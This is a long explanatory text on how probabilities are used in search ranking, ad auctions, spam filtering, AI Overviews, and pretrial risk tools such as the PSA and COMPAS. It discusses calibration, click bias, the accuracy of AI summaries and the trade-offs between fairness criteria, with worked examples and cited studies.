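Searchers must pass the upper position to reach the lower one, so v₁ is at least as large as v₂. The change is therefore never negative if a is more likely to be useful. Any list that breaks the principle has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Swapping such pairs repeatedly never makes the list worse, and eventually sorts the pages by probability.

To rank pages, the engine needs only the order of their probabilities. If its model squared them and gave P 0.25 and Q 0.09, the list would be the same. A model with badly calibrated outputs can therefore still rank pages perfectly.

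### When the most probable pages make a poor list

Suppose 60% of people who type "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal, and that any page on a topic satisfies everyone who wants that topic. Each car page has a 0.6 probability of being useful and each animal page 0.4, so ranking pages by this probability puts all the car pages first. If people read only two results, two car pages satisfy 60% of them, while one car page and one animal page satisfy everyone.

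The principle fails here because the usefulness of one page depends on the others. A searcher who isn't satisfied by the first car page wants the animal, so a second car page is useless to her. A better rule is to choose each page by how much it would add to the share of searchers satisfied by the pages above it. In the second position, another car page would add 0 and an animal page would add 0.4.

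The loss grows with the length of the list. In an example from *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013), nine pages each satisfy the same two thirds of searchers, and a tenth satisfies the remaining third. The principle puts the tenth page last, so searchers read an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4 results to find what they want. If that page is second, the average is 1.3. In a similar comparison, *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) finds that searches are shorter under the principle when pages are independent, and shorter with a more varied list when they aren't.

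Solving this problem requires information about which pages satisfy the same people, which more accurate probabilities for single pages would not provide. Google's public guide to its ranking systems describes a simpler remedy, a rule that usually limits each website to two pages in the top results. This adds variety of sources but not necessarily of meanings, since ten websites can all be about the car.

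Searchers also choose which pages to open from their titles and short extracts. *Click Efficiency* (2011) calls the impression these give "perceived relevance" and shows that, under some assumptions about when people give up, it is best to rank pages by relevance multiplied by perceived relevance. A page that would help 80% of its readers but whose title attracts only 30% of searchers scores 0.24. A page that would help 60% and attracts 50% scores 0.30, so it should come first.

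### Filtering spam and explicit pages

To decide whether to remove a page, the engine has to compare the page's spam probability with a threshold, so the order of the pages is not enough. With the error weights assumed earlier, it should hide pages whose probability of spam is above 0.8, including a page at 0.85. If the model squared its outputs, the order would not change, but that page would get 0.72 and stay in the results. The engineers could hide the same pages as before by lowering the threshold to 0.64. They therefore need either calibrated probabilities or a threshold fitted to this model's scores, and they have to check the threshold again whenever they update the model.

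Search engines can lower a page's rank instead of removing it. According to Google's spam policies, a page that breaks them may rank lower or not appear at all. Moving a good page from the third position to the thirtieth harms its owner less than removing it, so a lower probability of spam can justify the demotion. Most of this happens automatically, through a system Google calls SpamBrain. When a Google employee penalises a site by hand, the owner receives a notice and can ask for a review, but there is no such notice when a site loses its position because of an automated score.

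SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, has three settings, which remove explicit results, blur explicit images or leave the results alone. The best probability threshold for treating a result as explicit depends on who is searching. A parent might want a low threshold, so that few explicit pages get through, while an adult looking for pictures of skin or breast disease might want a high one. Google hasn't published its thresholds for spam or explicit material, or how it weighed the possible errors when setting them.

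### Ranking advertisements

The values of the click probabilities matter even when a search engine only needs to rank advertisements. Advertisers usually pay per click. If an advertiser pays its full bid for each click, the expected income from showing its ad once is the bid multiplied by the probability of a click.

| Ad | Bid per click | Click probability | Bid × probability | Bid × squared probability |
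|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 0.05 | $0.10 | 0.0050 |
| B | $5 | 0.03 | $0.15 | 0.0045 |

Ad B should come first, although people are less likely to click on it. Squaring the click probabilities leaves A ahead of B on clicks but reverses the ranking of the products, so the engine would show A first and earn $100 instead of $150 per 1,000 displays. Doubling both probabilities would not change the order, because it doubles both products. An error can reverse the order only if it changes some ads' click probabilities by a larger factor than others.

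The errors are easy to make because the probabilities are small. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment on a platform where people search for apps. About 5 million users made 26.3 million searches and installed 377,425 advertised apps, or 14 per 1,000 searches. An error of one percentage point in a probability this small can nearly double the estimated value of an ad or remove most of it. The platform also had to decide how many ads to show, which can't be determined by ranking them, so it randomly assigned users to see between one and six ads per search.

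That platform fills its ad slots through a generalised second-price auction. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place, so the click probabilities determine prices as well as positions. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 with a click probability of 0.05 and another bids $5 with 0.03. Multiplying each bid by its probability gives $0.20 and $0.15, so the first advertiser wins and pays $0.15 / 0.05 = $3.00 per click. If the engine takes the square root of both probabilities before multiplying, the same advertiser wins with the bids unchanged, but it pays $5 × √(0.03 / 0.05) = $3.87 per click.

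In August 2024, the court in the antitrust case United States v. Google found that Google had used an adjustment of this general kind, called squashing. Squashing narrowed the gap between the predicted click rates of the winner and the runner-up, which raised the price for the winner. According to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*, Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed rising prices but didn't realise that Google was causing them. Google's help pages for advertisers list the factors in ad ranking, including the bid, the expected click rate and the quality of the advertiser's page, but give no formula that an advertiser could use to check a price.

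### What is on record about Google's signals

Judge Amit Mehta (2025) recounts in *United States v. Google LLC*, his antitrust ruling on remedies, that Google paid billions to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. These agreements kept rivals from gathering the user data they needed to compete. In his 2024 ruling, he had found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years.

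Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president responsible for search, testified that a system called Navboost records what people clicked on for each query over 13 months. Navboost and other systems that need fairly little computing power reduce the candidates from tens of thousands of pages to a few hundred. Neural networks, which need more, then rescore only the top 20 or 30. In a 2016 presentation to staff, a Google engineer wrote that Google hardly looked at documents and instead judged them by how people reacted. The presentation predates Google's use of its current language models in search, so it may overstate the role of clicks today.

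According to exhibits from the remedies trial, Google also scores how well a page matches the topic of a query and the quality of the site, and it uses a popularity signal based on data from its Chrome browser. A Google engineer told the Justice Department that engineers design most signals by hand so that they know what to fix when something breaks. Waymo makes the same argument for representing objects explicitly in its driving system.

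The record doesn't give the current weight of each signal or show which scores are calibrated probabilities and which only rank pages, and someone would need this information to judge the probabilities. Outsiders won't learn it from the court's remedies either. The plaintiffs wanted Google to give competitors the popularity and quality signals for each page in its index, but according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Mehta excluded both and limited sharing of the remaining index data to one time. Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v Google search case* notes that the data-sharing order doesn't cover advertising data.

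### Clicks as training data

Engineers need many examples of useful and useless pages to train a model that predicts usefulness. Google pays people to rate results, but clicks are far more plentiful than ratings. The simplest way to use clicks is to label a result 1 if the searcher clicked on it and 0 if she saw the list and didn't.

The trouble is that people mostly click on what they look at, and they look at the top. A common model treats the probability of a click as the probability that the searcher examines the result multiplied by the probability that it appeals to her once she does. Suppose 90% of searchers examine the first position and 30% the fifth:

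| Position | Examined | Appeals if examined | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The page in fifth position is better than the page at the top, but it gets half as many clicks. A model that learns from these clicks will keep the worse page at the top, where it gets more clicks, and the next model will learn from those.

If the engineers know how often people examine each position, they can divide each page's click rate by that share and recover 0.4 and 0.6. They can estimate the shares by occasionally swapping results at random and comparing how many clicks the same page gets in different positions, though this shows some searchers a slightly worse list. The correction is imprecise for pages far down the list, because a page that 1% of searchers examine may have only a handful of clicks, each counted 100 times.

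Thorsten Joachims and colleagues studied how people make these clicks in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking the eyes of students who were answering questions with Google. The researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the order of all ten for others. Students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more often, even after the swap. Unequal attention can't explain that difference, so the students apparently trusted Google to have put the better page first. Dividing by the examined share would therefore correct only part of the bias.

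Joachims and colleagues found that comparisons within a list are more reliable than raw clicks. If a searcher skips the first two results and clicks on the third, she probably prefers it to those two. Preferences inferred this way matched human judgments about 80% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another about 90% of the time.

Even an unbiased click shows only that the title and extract attracted the searcher. Engineers can also consider later behaviour, such as whether the searcher soon returns to the results, but people return for different reasons, including to compare prices.

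### How much do searchers trust the order?

The position bias in clicks is also a form of reliance. *In Google We Trust* (2007), by Bing Pan, Joachims and colleagues, tested it using the same normal, swapped and reversed conditions. Students tended to choose links near the top even when the extracts for lower results were more relevant. With the reversed list, they noticed that something was wrong, looked at more results and took more care, but still found the right answer less often than students with the normal list. Both papers come from one research group and tested a few dozen students at most, long before people searched on phones or read AI summaries, so their exact figures are a poor guide to searchers now. The swap is still good evidence that position affects choice, because only the order of the pages changed.

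Following the order of results is usually sensible. If the top result is the better of two 80% of the time, a searcher who can't judge the extracts has good reason to click on it. But relying on the order misleads searchers when it is wrong, or when someone has arranged it for their own purposes.

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson studied that possibility in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015). In five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India read short descriptions of the candidates and then used a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the order of the results favoured one candidate, the other or neither. Epstein and Robertson report that a biased order could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that many participants showed no sign of noticing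 the bias. Placing one result that favoured the other candidate near the top made the bias even harder to notice.

The 20% is the increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, as a percentage of the number who supported that candidate before searching. If 50 of 100 people supported the candidate beforehand and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, but only 10 of the 100 have changed sides.

Critics have mainly objected to applying the experiments' results to elections. In most of the experiments, Americans chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew almost nothing, in a single session with no other information. Voters in a real campaign also have friends, news and advertising, and they search more than once. The experiment with Indian voters during the 2014 election answers part of this objection, but it found a smaller effect. The computer scientist Katharina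 Zweig argued in 2017 that such results do not translate directly into votes in a national election. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, replied in 2015 that Google had never reordered results to manipulate users. The experiments don't contradict him, because they tested the effect a biased order could have, not whether any search engine had one. They show that people with little prior knowledge can form an opinion from the order of pages without realising it. In a 2017 follow-up, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues found that a warning about biased rankings reduced the effect, and that alternating pages for the two candidates removed it.

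### One written answer instead of a list

A searcher can see whether several sources agree in a list of results, but usually not in a written answer from a language model. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2023 that compared the two kinds of search. In each of five tasks, 90 people were asked to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, measured by cargo space divided by length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that gave a written answer without links. For the fifth task, the researchers picked a car, the Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

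| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the fifth task, all 27 people who received a wrong answer from the AI tool chose the wrong car, and none of them checked by asking again about a single car or measurement. All 24 who received correct answers chose the right car. Eleven of these had broken the problem into four or more simple questions, which the model could handle. Afterwards, users of the AI tool and users of the search engine rated their results equally reliable.

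If these rates held for other questions, people would make more correct choices with the search engine once more than about 6% of the questions were like the fifth. The 6% is a rough figure because the three-point difference on the easy tasks may be due to chance. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, but a lower error rate wouldn't make the remaining errors easier to notice.

In another experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the numbers in the answers. A number was red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when generating it. One group saw only red highlights, another also saw green for higher probabilities, and a third saw plain text. On the difficult task, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Guessing would give 50%, so seeing the wrong answer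 in plain text was worse than seeing no answer. The highlights worked by prompting people to check. Of the 31 people in the highlighted groups who began the difficult task by asking for the full comparison, 15 asked a useful further question. On the previous task, where the answers were right, only 5 of 24 did.

The experiment's design favoured the highlights because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the difficult task. The red numbers therefore usually coincided with errors, and a further question produced the right answer. In real use, a search tool will sometimes give a wrong number a high probability, and a searcher may take the lack of red to mean that the number is correct. Even under the experiment's favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

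### AI Overviews and clicks

In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, written summaries that usually appear above the other results. Google shows a summary only when its systems have "high confidence in the quality of the responses", so whether one appears depends on another unpublished threshold.

Estimates of how often AI Overviews appear depend on which searches are sampled. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 46.1% for hobbies and leisure but 7.5% for politics, according to the researchers' university (WashU, 2026). Trending queries are often short names of people and events, which may be why the rate is higher among ordinary users.

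Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source in the Overview in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. But Google tends to show Overviews for questions that a sentence can answer, and people might have clicked less on those anyway. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query, though they don't claim that it proves cause and effect. They collected the result pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

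A field experiment removes most of this doubt. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension hid the Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on unpaid results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. The Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%. On searches that triggered none, the groups behaved alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. Agarwal (2026) presented revised results in July, in which the reduction was 39.8%. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

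Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports that the updated experiment found no measurable difference between clicks made with and without summaries in time on the site, or in how often people left at once or returned to the search. This counts against a reply Google could make, that the lost clicks were worth little. Participants were about equally satisfied with their searches whether they had Overviews or not, which is evidence against a large benefit to searchers. But a survey after two weeks could miss a few seconds saved on each search, which people may value without remembering.

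*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that the Overviews reduce visits from search to the English Wikipedia by about 100 million per month. The effect on what people read may differ where an AI answer draws on a single publisher's archive. When readers searched its website, The Washington Post showed a random subset of them an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five of its articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed 37,561 of these readers and found that the answers made their collective attention more diverse.

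Fewer clicks also mean less feedback for the ranking models. Someone who reads a summary and leaves may have found the answer, given up or believed something false, and the log is the same in all three cases. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) tries to fill this gap by pairing people's behaviour with their ratings of AI Overviews on a five-point scale. The ratings come from a controlled study and a pop-up questionnaire in a company's search engine. Satisfaction ratings don't show whether people were correctly informed, since users in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment were very satisfied with a tool that had misled many of them.

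### How often are the summaries right?

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to check Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so a reader who followed the links would often be unable to confirm a correct answer.

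Both percentages are uncertain. Oumi used its own AI model to check the answers, and that model makes mistakes. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. When OpenAI built SimpleQA, it kept questions that at least one AI model got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary searches may well be lower. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* reports that the result implies tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on 5 trillion searches a year. That calculation seems to assume every search produces an Overview. If only 13.7% of searches do, as Xu and colleagues measured, the same error rate would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. With the 42% that Agarwal and Sen observed, it would give about 22 million.

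Xu and colleagues checked support for individual claims instead of whole answers. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. In the text the researchers could retrieve, the pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the combined 11% is not an error rate. It also can't be compared directly with Oumi's 56%, which is a share of answers, not claims. The figures imply an average of about 13 claims per Overview, about 1.4 of them unsupported, so many answers can lack full support even if most claims are supported.

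The websites that the Overviews cited had higher credibility ratings on average than those in the first page of results, but a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claims. A searcher who sees a respected name among the sources therefore learns little about whether the summary reports that source correctly.

A searcher can decide whether to check an answer by the same reasoning as for referring a case. If an answer has a 9% chance of being wrong and a check would catch the error, checking is worthwhile when the effort is less than 9% of the harm from acting on a wrong answer. Two minutes of reading is therefore worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for a quiz question. But the 9% is an average over thousands of questions. Google's systems estimate their confidence in each response before displaying it, but the searcher sees only the text of the responses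 that pass, without the estimates.

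## How is a defendant's risk score made, and what does it mean?

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether, and on what conditions, to release a defendant before trial. It rates three risks separately: a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. Unlike Google's confidence estimates, PSA scores are easy for anyone to work out, using the full formula in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

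The foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, developed the tool with outside researchers. They started with 1,515,051 past cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, they then searched 960 possible risk factors for the strongest predictors.

### From a criminal record to points

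The PSA has nine factors, although some descriptions give ten. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) counts age plus nine factors from criminal history, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses similar wording. The official list is in *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the project that supports courts in using the PSA. Age is the first of the nine factors on that list, so only eight come from the charge and the record. The list also has two sub-items, which is why the table below has eleven rows.

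| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
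| Prior violent convictions: 1–2 / 3 or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years: 1 / 2 or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Suppose that police arrest Adam, who is 22, after a fight outside a bar, and that his county counts the charge as violent. He has an open shoplifting case and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a hearing eight months ago. His points are:

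- failure to appear: 1 (pending charge) + 1 (conviction) + 2 (missed hearing) = 4
- new arrest: 2 (age) + 3 (pending charge) + 1 (misdemeanor) + 1 (missed hearing) = 7
- new violent arrest: 2 (violent charge) + 1 (pending charge) + 1 (conviction) = 4

The developers chose the factors and the points. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the developers appear to have calculated the points with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded the results to whole numbers. Logistic regression can give each defendant a probability. Rounding makes the points easier to add up and check, but they are less exact and no longer show a probability.

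The factors also leave out most of the circumstances. A defendant who missed a hearing because they overslept gets the same two points as one who left the state. Scores also depend on a local choice, because each place decides which offences count as violent. In Multnomah County, Oregon, a group of judges, lawyers, victims' advocates and community representatives drew up the list.

### From points to scores and a flag

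The PSA converts the points for failure to appear and for a new arrest into two scores from 1 to 6.

| Score | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

Adam gets a 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for a new arrest. The PSA gives only a yes-or-no flag for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets the cut-off at four points, so Adam gets a flag even though he has no convictions for violent crime.

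The developers chose these boundaries too. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) explain that the developers merged point totals when they found no discernible difference in outcomes between them. Merging 3 and 4 points for failure to appear should therefore lose little information. The flag loses more, because it doesn't distinguish four points from seven or none from three.

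Small changes near a boundary can matter a lot. If Adam were a year older, his new-arrest score would be 4 instead of 5. If prosecutors had dropped the shoplifting case before the fight, his score would be 3 and he would have no violence flag. He has the flag because of the shoplifting charge, which is unproven and has nothing to do with violence.

### From scores to a recommendation

Each place that uses the PSA is supposed to draw up a grid that matches pairs of scores with levels of supervision, because the PSA itself makes no recommendations. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the group that draws up the grid usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and victim services. For their first grid, they have to use figures from elsewhere, because they don't yet know how often local defendants with each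 score miss court or are arrested again.

Adam's results lead to different recommendations in different places. In California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from Calaveras County's Superior Court and Probation Department puts his two scores at level 2, where the highest level is 3. A grid from the City of New Orleans puts the same scores at risk level 4 out of 5, and his violence flag raises him to 5. Under instructions from Arizona Courts, the flag alone leads to a recommendation of maximum conditions if the judge releases him. In Multnomah County, judges use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor someone they release, and they never see the flag.

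A single level also hides which risk is high. In New Orleans, a defendant who scores 6 for failure to appear and 4 for a new arrest is at level 5, and so is one who scores 3 for failure to appear and 6 for a new arrest, though different measures may help them. The guide reports that reminders of court dates improve attendance, while studies have not found that monitoring reduces arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids combining the PSA's results into one score and requires reports to show the defendant's result for every factor. A judge who reads the whole report can therefore work out which risk is high.

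Local committees must also decide how to handle serious charges. A person with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence scores very low, so many places add guidance for such cases. But Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against automatically raising the level because of the charge, since this can undermine the research behind the tool. It also advises against including detention in any grid, because the law allows detention only in limited circumstances.

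### What the scores mean as frequencies

To find out what a score means, researchers count how many released defendants with that score later missed court or were arrested. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, did this for 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico. The table compares their results with the rates printed on the Calaveras grid. (APPR's templates include results from the PSA's development, so the Calaveras rates may come from there rather than from local cases.)

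| Score | Missed court: New Mexico | Missed court: Calaveras grid | New arrest: New Mexico | New arrest: Calaveras grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 8% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 37% | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| 5 | 50% | 31% | 34% | 45% |
| 6 | 52% | 35% | 40% | 53% |

Adam's 5 for a new arrest therefore means a risk of 34% by one set of figures and 45% by the other. Even among defendants with the highest score, 60% in New Mexico had no new arrest. In Multnomah County, where Lovins and Magnuson studied 7,077 people whose cases had closed, the figure was 68%. A judge who takes "6 out of 6" to mean that a new arrest is almost certain will greatly overestimate the risk.

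The grid prints the chance that a defendant will not be arrested, such as "55% Likely Arrest Free" for a score of 5. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* recommends expressing scores this way, as a chance of success. This gives the same information as a 45% chance of arrest, but it is harder to read as a prediction of crime.

The violence flag is even easier to misread, because about nine in ten defendants with a flag had no new arrest for violence. In New Mexico, 12.7% of defendants with a flag had such an arrest, compared with 4.7% of those without a flag. In Multnomah County, the rates were 10.1% and 5.8%. By the cost rule, detaining everyone with a flag in New Mexico would make sense only if wrongly releasing someone were at least 6.9 times as bad as wrongly detaining someone.

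The flag also misses most of the people it is meant to find. The New Mexico rates imply that about 176 defendants with a flag and about 446 from the much larger group without one had a new arrest for violence, so the flag caught about 28% of those arrested. A similar calculation for Multnomah County gives 11%. Lovins and Magnuson support the county's decision not to show judges the flag.

The two scores do better. As with the mathematical conjectures, one can measure how often the scores put a random pair of defendants in the right order. This is called the area under the curve, or AUC, and guessing would give 0.5. For failure to appear, the AUC was 0.71 in New Mexico and 0.63 in Multnomah County. For new arrests, it was 0.68 and 0.66. Among felony defendants in Multnomah County, it was only 0.59 for both outcomes. These results are fairly typical, since a review of six pretrial tools cited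 by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still print the wrong rate beside a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies report calibration, which is how closely the predicted rates match actual outcomes. Rates can differ a lot even within one state. In New Mexico, 35% of defendants in one district missed court, compared with 21% in the other.

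### Arrests are not crimes

The PSA's developers originally called one of the outcomes "new criminal activity", but the term in newer documents is "new criminal arrest". The new term is better because the records show only arrests. Police arrest some innocent people and never catch many guilty ones.

This matters most when police watch one group more closely than another. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, and police arrest half of those offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A tool that predicted these rates perfectly would rate defendants in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although defendants in both commit crimes at the same rate. Comparing its predictions with later arrests wouldn't reveal the error, because the arrests have the same bias.

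The definition of an outcome also varies by place. APPR counts an arrest even if the police only issue a summons, whereas Lovins and Magnuson counted only bookings into jail. This may partly explain why their arrest rates are lower than New Mexico's. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds, for example by issuing a warrant, so the same absences lead to fewer recorded failures under a lenient judge than under a strict one.

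### Nobody sees what detained defendants would have done

The PSA's developers had to leave out about half of their cases because nobody can learn whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. This matters because courts do not detain people at random. Judges also consider information that the PSA does not use, such as a police officer's account of the arrest.

Suppose 100 defendants have the highest score for a new arrest. A judge detains 40 and releases 60, and police arrest 24 of those 60, or 40%. If the judge had released all 100, the arrest rate would have been between 24%, if none of the other 40 were arrested, and 64%, if all of them were. The records can't show where in that range the rate would fall. If the judge is good at spotting danger, 40% is too low for the whole group, and if the judge reacts to misleading signs, it may be too high.

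The released defendants' behaviour may also depend on how the court treated them. In the New Mexico study, courts ordered supervision for 39% of the defendants. If supervision prevented some missed hearings, the rates in the table are lower than they would have been without it.

The New Mexico figures may also understate the rate of missed hearings among people who were released. Severson and colleagues write that they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout, but they also report that 83% of their sample was released. If the other 17% stayed in jail and were counted as successes, the rate among those released was about 29% rather than 24%.

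### COMPAS and its deciles

COMPAS, another American risk tool, became much better known to the public than the PSA. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it, and courts have used it in bail and sentencing decisions, including the sentence that led to the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. COMPAS uses criminal records and a long questionnaire, which can include questions about a defendant's work, family and friends.

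COMPAS converts a defendant's raw score into a decile from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference group. A decile of 8 means that the raw score would fall in the eighth tenth of that group's scores, counting from the lowest. The decile doesn't give the probability that the defendant will reoffend, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance. If only 10% of the reference group reoffended, most people in even the top decile might not reoffend. Northpointe then grouped the deciles into low (1–4), medium (5–7) and high (8–10), so a defendant with an 8 gets the same label as one with a 10.

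With COMPAS, unlike the PSA, a defendant can't check the calculation. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), quotes researchers who complain that its developer refuses to share the factors, weights and scaling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it uses a fairly simple formula that adds up weighted factors, as the PSA does. So the main difference between the two tools is probably that the COMPAS formula is secret, not that it is more sophisticated.

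### ProPublica and Northpointe

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues. They obtained the COMPAS scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. They counted a score of "medium" or "high" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

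| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled medium or high, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high label. In Northpointe's reply, *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that the tool was fair because a medium or high label was about equally likely to be right for both groups, as the last row shows.

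Both sides had their figures right. They disagreed about which figures should be equal.

### Why the figures can't all be equal

Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 1,000 each. In both groups, 60% of the "high risk" labels are correct, and the tool misses 40% of the people who reoffend. The base rate, the share of people who reoffend, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
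|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 120 |
| All high-risk labels (60% correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The tool treats the groups alike by two reasonable standards, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get the "high risk" label in group A as in group B. This follows from the base rates, even if nobody intends it. If the false positive rate were 10% in both groups and the tool still missed 40% of reoffenders, 86% of the labels would be correct in group A and 60% in group B, so "high risk" would mean something different in each group.

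Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

PPV, FPR and FNR can't all be the same in two groups with different base rates unless the tool makes no false positives or finds no reoffenders.

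The formula doesn't justify the whole gap that ProPublica found. In Broward County, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. If the false negative rates had been equal and the other figures the same, the ratio would have been about 1.4. The rest of the gap arose because the tool labeled a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones as high risk.

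Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns probabilities, so it applies even if nobody turns them into labels. They considered three conditions:

- the probabilities are calibrated within each group
- people who reoffend have the same average probability in both groups
- people who don't reoffend have the same average probability in both groups

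Let y be the average probability for people in a group who reoffend, and x the average for those who don't. If the tool is calibrated, the average probability for the whole group equals its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranging gives

x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p).

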